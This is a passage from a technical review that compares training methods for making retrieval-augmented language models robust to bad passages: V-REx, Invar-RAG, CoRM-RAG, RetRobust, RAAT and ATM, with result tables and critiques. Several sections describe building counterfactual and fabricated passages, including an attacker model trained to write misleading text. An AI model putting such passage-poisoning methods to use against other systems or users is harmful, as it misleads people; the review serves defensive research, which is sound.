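V-REx can go wrong when some environments contain more unavoidable error than others, and retrieval conditions differ in this way. If the answer is neither in a noisy prompt nor stored in the model's parameters, training on how to read passages cannot reduce the risk to the level seen with golden passages.

Krueger and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this situation. Their proof that equal risks reveal the true causes of the target assumes that the input contains those causes and that the target is equally hard to predict from them for every input. A prompt without the answer violates the first assumption, and a mixture of prompts with and without it violates the second. They warn that V-REx can't distinguish errors caused by too little learning from errors caused by inherently unpredictable data, so it may force equally bad predictions everywhere.

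Suppose the lowest attainable risks in the earlier example were 0.2, 0.8 and 1.7. The model would then be 0.1 above the minimum in each environment, but V-REx would still penalise the variance of 0.38. One could subtract the attainable minimum from each risk before computing the variance, but nobody knows that minimum for a real question set.

A model can reduce the variance in several undesirable ways. It can do worse on golden passages, as in the example. It can memorise the answers to the training questions, which lowers the noisy risk during training but doesn't help with new questions. Or it can ignore the passages. The discussion of standard fine-tuning used two invented habits, copying the most likely phrase and checking whether the passage answers the question. Adding a third, always answering from memory, shows when the objective favours ignoring the passages.

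| Habit | Risk with golden passage | Risk without | Sum | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.10 |
| Checking | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| Memory only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |

Checking is the best habit, and it already has the lowest loss without the variance penalty (β = 0). Standard fine-tuning favoured copying when 95% of the training passages were golden, but V-REx weights each environment equally regardless of size, and this alone is enough to favour checking instead. The variance penalty adds nothing useful here, and once β exceeds about 3.1, it gives memory-only answering the lowest loss. A fair test of the penalty would therefore compare V-REx with standard fine-tuning on equally balanced data.

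The original IRM objective would rule out a representation that records only the most likely phrase, because that phrase is usually right in one environment and wrong in the other. It would allow one that also records whether the passage supports the phrase, even though the risks in the two environments remain unequal. Replacing IRM with V-REx therefore matters most when environments differ in difficulty, as retrieval conditions do.

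IRM might not add much to standard training either. The right answer given the whole prompt is usually the same in every environment, so the environments differ mainly in which prompts they contain. Krueger and colleagues don't expect IRM to improve on standard training in such cases. They argue that V-REx still can, by making a model with limited capacity devote enough of that capacity to rare inputs. If this is how V-REx helps with retrieved passages, its benefit may well be smaller in models with more capacity.

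Ding and colleagues' evaluation can't show which of these things happened, because they test every model on the five top-ranked passages and don't report separate scores for prompts with and without a golden passage. A higher overall score could hide a lower score on prompts with a golden passage.

### Environments that would expose a shortcut

A better choice of environments would keep the answer available and vary how well some superficial clue predicts it, as in the coloured-digits example. Some pairs of retrieval environments come much closer to this than others.

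| Pair of environments | What changes | Can the risks be equal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden passage ranked first in 90% of prompts, or in 70%, and lower down in the rest | How well rank indicates where the answer is | Yes, if the model reads all positions equally well |
| Golden passage beside an irrelevant passage, or beside a hard negative | How tempting the other passage is | Nearly |
| Golden passage, or irrelevant passages only | Whether the prompt contains the answer | Only for questions the model can answer from memory |
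| Golden passage, or a counterfactual passage only | Whether the text is true | Only if the model trusts its memory over the text |

With the first pair of environments, a model that copies from the top passage has a different risk in each, and it can remove the difference by reading the other passages. The second pair does the same for a model that trusts any passage resembling the question. In each of the other two pairs, the environments differ mostly in difficulty. These pairs can still help detect a model that copies too readily, but the penalty will persist after the model stops doing so, because one environment is still harder than the other.

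The third pair would be more suitable if the training target were an abstention whenever the prompt lacks the answer. A model that detects the missing answer could then achieve a low loss in both environments. But it would also learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered from memory. This target would work less well for counterfactual passages, because no answer is visibly missing from them.

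The shortcut's reliability also has to differ enough between environments. Qiao and Low tested V-REx on photographs of birds, where the background is a shortcut for predicting species, and of celebrities, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. In the more realistic versions of these datasets, the shortcut's reliability differed by less than two percentage points between environments, compared with ten for the coloured digits. They suggest this is one reason the method's advantage on the digits didn't carry over to the photographs. In eight comparisons on the photographs, with and without added label noise, V-REx did better than standard training on the worst-performing group in five, by up to 4.5 points, and worse in three, by up to 3.2 points.

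### An invariance loss for the retriever

The retriever can also be trained for invariance, so that fewer bad passages reach the answering model. In *Invar-RAG*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use LLaMA-2-7B for both retrieval and answering, with a separate small set of added weights for each task. They were concerned that a retriever built on a language model might rank passages differently when the user rephrases the question or the amount of context changes.

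Running LLaMA over an entire text collection would take a lot of compute, so a much smaller model first turns the passages into vectors. The basic retrieval loss trains the system to score these vectors as it would score LLaMA's own representations of the passages. This alignment loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Liu and colleagues add an invariance loss to the alignment loss. They rewrite the question and resize the context, which gives four combinations of original and altered inputs. They score each retrieved passage by how probable the reference answer becomes when LLaMA reads it. The highest-scoring passages form the "invariant pattern" and the rest form the "variant pattern". The system then computes the alignment loss on the invariant passages together with different subsets of the variant ones, and uses the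 variance of those losses as the penalty.

This resembles V-REx, with each subset as an environment. But every environment contains the same useful passages, so it is more reasonable to require equal losses here than across golden and noisy prompts. The word "invariant" is a little misleading, because Liu and colleagues choose these passages for their usefulness without checking that this stays constant across environments.

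They trained the system on five other datasets and tested it on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, a set of questions about entities in the database Wikidata. The table compares the full system with a version that lacks only the invariance loss. Retrieval accuracy is the share of questions for which the top five passages contain the answer. In their version of exact match, any output that includes the reference answer counts as correct.

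| Question set | Retrieval accuracy without → with | Exact match without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 71.5 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 75.3 |
| Natural Questions | 77.5 → 80.5 | 55.4 → 56.2 |
| PopQA | 69.5 → 73.5 | 52.4 → 53.6 |

The invariance loss added 2.5 to 4 points to retrieval accuracy but only 0.7 to 1.2 points to exact match. Removing the basic alignment training had a much larger effect, lowering retrieval accuracy by 10.5 to 14 points. The scores are averages over five runs, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so the small gains in exact match are hard to judge.

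The full system beat the best rival combination of retriever and LLaMA-2-7B by 1.2 to 2.5 points of exact match. Without the separate fine-tuning for answering, it fell slightly below the best rival on all three question sets, so better retrieval alone wasn't enough to produce better answers. The main tests use ordinary questions and don't measure how much the rankings change when someone rewrites them. Liu and colleagues illustrate such changes with a single question, about the man behind The Chipmunks. Their results show somewhat better retrieval, but they don't establish that the system is harder to mislead.

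### Passages that survive a misleading question

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied the question to find passages that keep the answer correct. They designed their system, CoRM-RAG, for users whose questions contain mistakes. For example, someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours may receive passages that repeat this false claim, because those passages match the question best.

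To create training data, a language model rewrites each question in three ways without changing its correct answer:

- A false premise introduces a wrong entity, as in "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?"
- Confirmation bias builds in a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that Steve Jobs still runs Apple.
- A distraction adds an unrelated sentence, for instance about the eyes of the mantis shrimp.

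The retriever fetches passages for the original question and for each of five altered versions. A teacher model, Qwen-3-14B, then tries to answer every altered version with each passage. A passage's robustness score is the share of versions that the teacher answers correctly:

s(d) = (1/K) Σₖ 1[teacher's answer to version k with passage d is correct]

Computing this score for every new question would be slow, so Liu and colleagues train a smaller model, the Evidence Critic, to predict it. Each training group contains one passage with a positive score, retrieved for the original question, and ten passages with a score of zero, retrieved for an altered question. When the system is in use, the critic re-ranks the top 100 passages. It can also remove passages that score below a chosen threshold, and the system abstains if none remain.

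Liu and colleagues describe this as demanding invariance, but the score has no variance term. It averages answer correctness, so a passage that leads to the same wrong answer every time gets zero. This avoids V-REx's incentive to make good cases worse. However, even a useless passage can score well if the teacher can answer from memory. The critic still seems to have learned something about which passages are useful, because it ranked a passage containing the answer first for 48.3% of the altered questions where one was available, against 36.5% for a standard re-ranker.

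The main test, Biased-NQ, consists of 3,610 altered questions from Natural Questions. Qwen-3-8B wrote the answers.

| Re-ranking method | Original questions | Altered questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard re-ranker | 46.1 | 40.9 |
| Re-ranker trained on altered questions | 54.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o as re-ranker | 54.5 | 51.0 |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9 | 52.6 |

CoRM-RAG beat the standard re-ranker by 11.7 points on altered questions. Training an ordinary re-ranker on such questions gave 7.1 of those points, which leaves 4.6 for the new scoring and ranking method. Even 4.6 may be too high, because CoRM-RAG may have trained on more data. Liu and colleagues describe the training data as the same for both, but also write that CoRM-RAG's data volume matches the baseline's only when it uses one altered version per question instead of five. They report that CoRM-RAG still scored higher in that setting.

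Abstention worked well on the same test. When the system declined the 20% of questions with the lowest critic scores, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 52.6% to 62.0%. It would have answered only about 15% of the declined questions correctly. Declining half of the questions raised accuracy to 78.0% but also discarded about a quarter of the correct answers.

The stability depended on which model wrote the answers. When GPT-4o used CoRM-RAG's passages, accuracy fell by 1.9 points between original and altered questions, compared with 6.9 points with the standard re-ranker. With Llama-3-8B, the difference was smaller, with drops of 6.7 and 8.7 points. A critic trained on one model's mistakes may therefore protect another model less well.

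Accuracy also depended on which alterations the critic was trained on. When Liu and colleagues left false premises out of its training, accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 50.2% to 45.4%, while accuracy on questions with distractions changed little. Leaving out confirmation bias lowered accuracy on that kind of question from 53.5% to 45.2%. Biased-NQ contains the same three kinds of alteration as the training data, although a different model wrote them. On TruthfulQA, an outside test built around common misconceptions, CoRM-RAG scored 47.0%, only 1.2 points above the ordinary re-ranker trained on altered questions.

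## What do adversarial losses add to training on noisy passages?

An adversarial loss concentrates training on the condition the model currently handles worst. Like V-REx, it needs bad passages in the training data. Those passages may help even under the ordinary loss, so a fair test compares the adversarial loss with standard fine-tuning on the same passages. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used Llama-2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which are now several generations old.

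### Bad passages under the ordinary loss

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) changed only the training data. Their method, RetRobust, gives each training question one passage, chosen with equal probability from the top search result, a low-ranked result (ninth on average) and the top result for a different question. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B with the ordinary loss on only 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, and each training run took at most three and a half hours on a single GPU.

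Training a model to answer when its passage is useless could teach it to make up answers when it doesn't know them. To reduce this risk, Yoran and colleagues dropped the Natural Questions items that a version of GPT-3 got wrong. This is only a partial safeguard, since the model they trained, Llama-2-13B, may not know everything GPT-3 knew.

The training also used two sets of multi-step questions. 2WikiMQA includes questions such as where the father of Isabella of Bourbon died. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. For both, the model writes intermediate questions and receives a passage for each, so a bad passage can lead to poor follow-up questions as well as a wrong answer.

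The table compares RetRobust with a model trained without passages and a model trained only on top results. It averages the scores over the three question sets, with three training runs for each model. The scores are F1 for 2WikiMQA and exact match for the other two.

| Passages in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | RetRobust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top result | 58.2 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
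| Low-ranked result | 48.1 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Irrelevant passage | 46.0 | 45.3 | 48.4 |

RetRobust scored 3.2 points higher than a model trained on top results when the passages were irrelevant, but less than half a point higher otherwise. With irrelevant passages, it scored about the same as a model trained and tested without passages (48.7), as we would expect if it had learned to ignore them.

The pattern fits the models' training data. A search engine's top result is sometimes a hard negative, so the data for the model trained on top results included some hard negatives, but no irrelevant passages fetched for other questions. The low-ranked results in the test are the closest thing here to hard negatives, although some contain the answer. They also mislead differently from irrelevant passages. Yoran and colleagues examined Natural Questions items that Llama-2-13B, before any fine-tuning,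 answered correctly without a passage and wrongly with one, and found the wrong answer in the passage 77% of the time for low-ranked results and 37% of the time for irrelevant passages. RetRobust thus helped mainly against irrelevant passages, which are the easiest bad passages to recognise.

### The RAAT loss, step by step

Fang and colleagues argue that a fixed mixture of bad passages is hard to get right, because the best types and amounts of noise have to be found by trial and error. In their method, retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT), the model's current losses determine which passages it trains on. Each question goes through the following steps:

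1. The question appears in four prompts. One contains a golden passage alone, and the others contain a golden passage together with an irrelevant passage, a hard negative or a counterfactual passage.
2. The model computes the ordinary loss for each prompt.
3. The largest and smallest of the four losses enter the adversarial loss: L_ada = L_max + w · (L_max − L_min)², with w = 0.1.
4. An extra linear layer predicts which of the four kinds of prompt the model has read. Its cross-entropy loss is L_cls.
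5. The model's weights are then adjusted to reduce 2 · L_ada + L_cls.

L_max applies worst-case training to one question at a time. The squared gap discourages the model from specialising in one kind of bad passage. The classifier encourages the model to represent the differences between kinds of passage internally, in the hope that it will use them when answering.

Training on 4,500 questions for two epochs took 9,000 updates. In about 65% of these updates, the prompt with the largest loss contained a hard negative or a counterfactual passage. In the rest, it contained the golden passage alone or with an irrelevant passage. This suggests the four losses were often close, since adding a bad passage should otherwise make a prompt harder.

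### A negative weight on the easiest prompt

Suppose the four losses for a question are 0.3, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.8 (invented numbers). The adversarial loss is 1.8 + 0.1 × 1.5² = 2.025. Its derivative with respect to each loss is the weight of that prompt in the update. The hardest prompt has weight 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.3, the easiest has −2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = −0.3, and the other two have weight 0. The table compares these weights with those of V-REx, treating the four prompts as environments and scaling all weights to sum to 1.

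| Prompt | Loss | Ordinary loss | V-REx, β = 1 | RAAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden passage only | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.3 |
| With irrelevant passage | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| With hard negative | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0 |
| With counterfactual passage | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.3 |

V-REx gives the easiest environment a negative weight only when β is large enough (above 3.2 in this example). RAAT's formula does so whenever the losses differ, however small w is, because L_min appears only in the penalty. The worst-case objective with negative weights in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the same weights of 1.3 and −0.3 for two environments if no weight may fall below −0.3. Those weights are fixed, whereas RAAT's move towards 1 and 0 as the losses converge. With a gap of 0.3 instead of 1.5, RAAT's weights would be 1.06 and −0.06.

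As with V-REx, a negative weight on the easiest prompt, the one with the smallest loss, does not necessarily make the model worse at it. If the gradients of the largest and smallest losses have equal length, the smallest loss rises only if their cosine similarity is below about 0.23. The two prompts share the question, the golden passage and the target answer, so their gradients are probably more similar than that.

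RAAT also largely avoids the main problem with applying V-REx to retrieval, which is that some conditions are unavoidably harder than others. Every RAAT prompt contains a golden passage, so a good enough reader could reach a similarly low loss on all four prompts. The counterfactual prompt is a partial exception because it contains two conflicting answers, and the text may not show which is right.

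### Separating the loss from the data

Fang and colleagues made the comparison that matters most here by training Llama-2-7B with the ordinary loss on all four versions of each question, so this model and RAAT saw the same kinds of prompt. The table gives exact match on 3,000 test questions, 1,000 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The column headings show what accompanied the golden passage.

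| Training | Nothing | Irrelevant | Hard negative | Counterfactual | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden passages only | 74.03 | 72.73 | 66.33 | 65.40 | 69.62 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 72.97 | 68.30 | 68.43 | 70.88 |
| All four versions, ordinary loss | 80.17 | 81.20 | 78.33 | 79.23 | 79.73 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 | 82.23 |
| RAAT without classifier | 82.77 | 82.27 | 80.63 | 81.20 | 81.71 |
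| RAAT without squared gap | 83.03 | 79.86 | 80.57 | 82.80 | 81.57 |

RAAT's average is 12.6 points higher than that of training on golden passages only. Changing the data adds 10.1 points and changing the loss adds 2.5, so about four fifths of the gain comes from the data. A simple fixed mixture with equal shares of the four versions came close to RAAT, which weakens the argument that such mixtures need careful tuning.

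The 10.1-point gain doesn't all reflect robustness to bad passages, because the model trained on four versions also improved by 6.1 points on prompts with only a golden passage. It had four times as many training examples, which may have made it a better reader in general. Training on golden passages for four times as long would show how much of the gain comes from the amount of training, but Fang and colleagues don't report such a run. Their training mixture also contained exactly the combinations that appear in the test. RetRobust was trained with one passage per question and no deliberately altered ones, which may be why it gained only 1.3 points.

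The 2.5 points from the loss are even harder to describe as robustness. When a bad passage joined the golden one, average scores fell by 5.9 points for the model trained on golden passages, 0.6 for the model trained on all four versions with the ordinary loss, and 1.1 for RAAT. RAAT scored higher than the ordinary-loss model in every condition, but its largest lead (2.9 points) was on prompts without any bad passage. Training on all four versions with the ordinary loss had already removed nearly all of the harm done by bad passages in this test, so RAAT's loss had little left to remove.

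Removing one part of RAAT at a time had small effects. Without the classifier, the average score fell by 0.5 points. Without the squared gap, it fell by 0.7, nearly all because of a 2.9-point drop with irrelevant passages, while the score with counterfactual passages rose by 0.7. This fits the purpose of the squared gap, which is to keep training from concentrating on the hardest prompts at the expense of an easier kind. The score on golden passages alone hardly changed, so there is no sign that the negative weight harmed it.

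With 3,000 questions and accuracy near 80%, a single score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and Fang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs. RAAT's overall lead over the ordinary loss is probably real, but the classifier's contribution could be noise. They also don't report how many updates the ordinary-loss model received, so the comparison may not completely isolate the effect of the loss.

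Other evidence also suggests that the classifier matters little. Fang and colleagues plotted the model's internal state after it read each kind of prompt. After RAAT training, prompts with counterfactual passages formed a separate cluster, while the other three kinds stayed close together, so the model seems to have learned mainly one of the intended distinctions. *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a mixture of golden and distracting passages, with only the final answer as supervision, made models much more robust, and that they may not need to judge relevance separately.

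Filtering passages by such a judgement can even lower accuracy. Yoran and colleagues tried a separate model that rejected any passage that didn't support the proposed answer, leaving Llama-2-13B to answer from memory. Without fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 28.2% to 29.6% with irrelevant passages, but lowered it from 41.0% to 38.4% with top results, because the filter also rejected useful passages.

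### A golden passage in every test prompt

The high scores in RAAT's test depend on how Fang and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those for which at least two of the ten retrieved passages contained the answer. This left 1,833 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 1,057 of the 2,032 in WebQuestions. They needed two such passages because they altered one to make the counterfactual passage. ChatGPT supplied the false answer based on the correct one, according to the notes to their published code.

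The test therefore measures whether a model can find the right answer in a prompt that always contains it. It doesn't measure whether the model can answer from memory or abstain when every passage is bad. A model trained this way might learn a new shortcut, which is to assume that the answer is always somewhere in the prompt. Ding and colleagues retrained RAAT on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and tested it with the five top-ranked passages, whether or not they contained the answer. Its average exact match was 40.6, slightly below the 41.1 of random-passage training.

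RAAT scored 82.1% when the prompt contained a golden passage with the right answer and a counterfactual passage with a false answer, only one point less than with the golden passage alone. This result needs particular care because Llama-2-7B may have known many of the answers already. It may also have learned to detect altered passages, for instance because the new name doesn't fit the surrounding text. Fang and colleagues made the training and test passages in the same way, so such a clue would help in their test but not against a false passage that someone wrote from scratch.

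### Training against a model that writes false passages

RAAT selects from bad passages that exist before training starts. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model, the attacker, to write new ones. The attacker is based on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the generator, which answers the questions, is based on Llama-2-7B.

The generator first goes through ordinary fine-tuning on questions with retrieved passages. Some of the examples have a single passage, some have none, and some ask it to pick out the passage that contains the answer. Rounds of adversarial training follow, each with these steps:

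1. The attacker reads a question and a highly ranked passage, and writes several passages in a similar style that contain false information.
2. The generator reads each false passage on its own. The attacker's reward is the generator's perplexity on the correct answer, meaning the exponential of its average loss per token. If the generator gives each token of the right answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; if the probability falls to 0.1, it is 10.
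3. For each question, the passages with the highest and lowest perplexity form a pair. The attacker trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred text of a pair more probable and the other less so. Here the preferred text is the more misleading passage.
4. The false passages join the retrieved ones in a shuffled list, and the generator trains to give the correct answer from it.

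The generator's loss has two parts. With D for the original list of passages and D′ for the attacked list, it is

−Σₜ log P(aₜ | D′) + α · Σₜ KL[ P(· | D) ‖ P(· | D′) ]

where each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. The first part is the ordinary loss on the attacked list. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are the same with and without the false passages. Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.2.

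ATM's divergence term requires stricter stability than V-REx. V-REx compares average losses, so a model can satisfy it while giving quite different answers under different conditions. ATM compares the model's token-by-token predictions for the same question with the original and attacked passage lists. This requirement is also more reasonable, because the attacked list contains every passage in the original and the right answer stays the same.

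The two predictions can still be brought into agreement partly by making the model less confident on the original list. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 with the original list and 0.6 with the attacked one, and a single wrong token has the rest. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, which adds about 0.05 to an ordinary loss of 0.51. As written, the formula raises the 0.6 but also lowers the 0.9, about half as strongly. The ordinary loss doesn't directly oppose this, since it applies only to the attacked list. V-REx has a similar weakness, and a larger α makes it worse.

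The attacker became more effective over successive rounds. For a question about Natalie Portman's character in *Star Wars*, whose answer is Padmé Amidala, an early false passage gave her a secret role as a Sith Lord. In later rounds, the attacker invented names such as "Padmé Amidicla". These near-misses earn more reward because a passage that repeats a misspelling makes the correct spelling less probable. They are effective against exact-match scoring, but perhaps aren't the errors that users most need protection from.

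In *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to systems that retrieve several times before answering. They alternate between revising noisy passages to lower the model's reward and training the model by reinforcement learning to raise it, starting with easy examples and moving to harder ones.

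### What the divergence term adds

Zhu and colleagues tested each model on ten passages per question, the five ranked highest in retrieval and five fabricated by a larger model, Mixtral-8×7B. They also varied α. At α = 0, the generator trains on the attacker's passages with only the ordinary loss. The table shows exact match after the second round of adversarial training.

| Generator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
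| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adversarial training | 46.26 | 57.81 | 44.93 |
| α = 0 | 46.88 | 58.79 | 43.71 |
| α = 0.1 | 53.39 | 59.56 | 44.43 |
| α = 0.2 | 54.21 | 59.77 | 47.28 |
| α = 0.5 | 44.36 | 57.31 | 45.14 |

At α = 0.2, the divergence term added 7.3 points on Natural Questions, 1.0 on TriviaQA and 3.6 on WebQuestions. Its average benefit across the three sets was 1.7 points after the first round, 4.0 after the second and 3.5 after the third. At α = 0.5, the generator did worse on average than before adversarial training, and its score on Natural Questions fell in every round, reaching 41.7.

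Most of RAAT's gain came from the data, but in ATM, training on the attacker's passages with the ordinary loss (α = 0) achieved almost nothing. The average was 49.7 before adversarial training and between 49.6 and 49.8 in the three rounds that followed. One likely reason is that ATM's generator had already trained on ordinary retrieved passages, which include hard negatives, while RAAT's weakest comparison model had trained only on golden passages. Another is that the false passages in ATM's training and test came from different models, so the generator couldn't benefit as much from familiarity with how they were made.

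The false passages still mattered when combined with the divergence term. On Natural Questions, the generator's F1 was 55.7 before adversarial training. After one round, it was 58.9 with both the false passages and the term, 56.7 with only the false passages, and 54.4 with only the term. Neither produced the full gain alone, so the gain here can't be divided cleanly between data and loss.

The comparison at α = 0 is also flawed because the generator then trains only on the attacked list, while computing the divergence requires it to process the original list too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing both versions of each question. A fairer control would train on both lists with the ordinary loss, as Fang and colleagues did with their four versions.

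### The three methods on the same test

Zhu and colleagues also ran RetRobust and RAAT on their test. RAAT scored 48.1 on Natural Questions and 45.1 on WebQuestions, below ATM's 54.2 and 47.3 after the second round. On TriviaQA, RAAT scored 60.6 to ATM's 59.8, although ATM was ahead on F1. RetRobust scored 47.3 on Natural Questions, 58.4 on TriviaQA and 38.1 on WebQuestions, despite using a 13-billion-parameter model. Its low score on WebQuestions is partly due to format. When any output containing the reference answer counted as correct, RetRobust came first on that set with 49.5%, ahead of ATM with 48.9%.

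This ranking is weak evidence about the losses, because the methods also differ in their training data. RetRobust trained on about 1,000 questions or fewer from each set and RAAT on 4,500 in total, whereas ATM drew on the training splits of all three question sets in the test. Only ATM also trained on passages that a language model had fabricated, the kind of bad passage the test contains.

The ranking also depended on which model wrote the false passages. When Llama-3-70B wrote them instead of Mixtral, RetRobust scored 49.1 on Natural Questions and ATM at most 46.3. ATM's average across the three question sets still rose from a starting 43.7 to 46.9 after the second round and 47.6 after the third. On PopQA, which wasn't part of its training, exact match rose from 34.1 to 42.1 in the first round, fell to 37.6 in the second and recovered to 40.2 in the third. Adversarial training helped in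 each case, but the size of the benefit and the best round to stop at varied. A developer would need a test set that resembled future false passages to know when to stop.

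## Do the robust losses still beat standard fine-tuning in stronger models?

Most of the gains from RAAT and ATM were measured on Llama-2, so it is unclear whether newer models would benefit too. Ding and colleagues compared V-REx, RAAT and several kinds of standard fine-tuning on older and newer models. They concluded that elaborate robust training helps weak models a lot but strong models very little, so developers of strong models can train on randomly chosen passages instead.

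In their scores, V-REx clearly beat random-passage training on only one model, Llama-2-7B. It had no clear lead on Llama-3-8B or on two Qwen models, even though both Qwen models were slightly worse at the task than Llama-2-7B after the same simple training. RAAT didn't beat random-passage training on either model for which they report results.

### The models, the questions and the training

The main comparison uses two pairs of chat models, each with an older and a newer generation. Meta released Llama-2-7B in July 2023 and Llama-3-8B in April 2024. Alibaba released Qwen1.5-7B in February 2024 and Qwen2.5-7B in September 2024. All four have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the models in each pair are nearly the same size.

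The table gives the sizes of the four question sets:

| Question set | Training questions | Test questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 90,447 | 7,405 |
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 8,757 |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 8,837 |
| WebQuestions | 2,474 | 278 |

The five passages in each test prompt apparently came from Contriever, a neural network trained without labelled examples to match questions with passages. The prompt included an instruction to answer with a short phrase instead of a sentence, and three examples, such as "Paris" for the capital of France.

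The training strategies fall into two groups. Most of them change only the passages and keep the ordinary loss:

- Four strategies give each training question one passage, which is either golden, top-ranked, random or irrelevant. The random one is what "random-passage training" refers to here, and it comes from the question's own retrieval results.
- RetRobust mixes passages of different quality.
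- A baseline called RALM, short for retrieval-augmented language model, usually scores lowest.

RAAT and V-REx (labelled IRM in the study) change the loss as well. Ding and colleagues trained every model for at most three epochs.

### Measured against random-passage training

V-REx added 44.5 points of exact match over the untrained Llama-2 and 12.1 over the untrained Llama-3. This drop probably overstates how much value V-REx lost between the two generations, because the untrained Llama-2 started from an average of 2.21. Its score was that low partly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. On WebQuestions, it matched none of the 278 reference answers exactly, yet its F1 was 13.1.

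Training on irrelevant passages can't teach a model to find the answer in a text, but it still teaches the model to reply with a short name or date, so it gives a rough idea of how much format matters. This training raised Llama-2's exact match on HotpotQA from 3.30 to 31.01, about the same as random-passage training (30.94). On the two Qwen models, it produced nearly nine tenths of the average gain from random-passage training. Most of the gain in these scores from fine-tuning therefore had little to do with handling bad passages.

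Training on random passages is a better baseline because it teaches the same answer format with the ordinary loss. The table shows exact match averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Untrained | Random-passage training | RAAT | V-REx | V-REx's lead over random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.21 | 41.07 | 40.64 | 46.72 | +5.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.78 | 48.30 | 44.31 | 46.86 | −1.44 |
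| Qwen1.5-7B | 29.98 | 39.40 | not reported | 37.73 | −1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.96 | 40.72 | not reported | 40.56 | −0.16 |

RAAT trailed random-passage training by 0.43 points on Llama-2 and 3.99 on Llama-3. The gap widened, but this doesn't show an advantage disappearing in the stronger model, because RAAT had none on Llama-2. RAAT led in Fang and colleagues' experiment, where every prompt contained a golden passage, but some of the prompts here don't.

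V-REx had an advantage on Llama-2 but lost it on Llama-3. Its score barely changed between the two models (46.72 and 46.86), while random-passage training improved by 7.2 points. Llama-3 could do better than 46.86 on these questions, since simple training took it to 48.30. Perhaps V-REx held it back, because a penalty weight β that suits one model may be wrong for another. A search over β on each model would test this, but Ding and colleagues don't report one.

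The two Qwen models show no comparable decline. V-REx trailed random-passage training on the older model and nearly caught up on the newer one. By F1, it went from 1.27 points behind to 0.11 points ahead. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the loss helped newer generations less, but two models with one reported score each are weak evidence of a trend.

After random-passage training, Llama-2 scored 41.07, slightly above both Qwen models, so it was not the weakest model by that measure. If V-REx helped models that are weak at answering from retrieved passages, it should have helped the Qwen models at least as much as Llama-2. The Qwen models may be stronger in some other respect that makes V-REx unnecessary, but showing this would require a measure of strength other than the scores in this experiment. So far, the benefit fades with strength in one pair of models, and some other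 difference between Llama-2 and all three other models would explain that as well as strength does.

### The lead on Llama-2

The four-set average gives WebQuestions, with 278 test questions, the same weight as TriviaQA, with 8,837. One question changes the WebQuestions score by 0.36 points and the average by 0.09. V-REx's lead on Llama-2 relies on this small set. HotpotQA has over 26 times as many test questions, and V-REx's lead there was 3.4 points.

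WebQuestions also flatters V-REx on the Qwen models, where the comparison for each question set is as follows:

| V-REx's lead over random-passage training | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −1.88 | −3.37 | +1.80 | −3.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.67 | −1.29 | +2.16 | −0.84 |

V-REx's two leads on WebQuestions amount to five and six questions. Without WebQuestions, its average deficit grows to 2.8 points on Qwen1.5 and 0.9 on Qwen2.5. The Qwen1.5 deficits on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are too large to attribute to the choice of test questions.

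V-REx may do relatively well on WebQuestions because that dataset has about one thirtieth as many training questions as the others, though this is a guess. V-REx needs losses from several retrieval conditions, and if each question appears under all of them, the model sees several prompts per question. That could help most where training questions are scarce, even with β set to zero.

V-REx's lead on Llama-2 also depends partly on which simple method it is compared with. In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues put three passages in each training prompt and varied how many were random and how many were golden. Llama-2 averaged 43.76 when all three were random, which reduces V-REx's lead from 5.65 to 2.96 points. On HotpotQA, V-REx scored 34.38, slightly below the 34.74 from training with three random passages.

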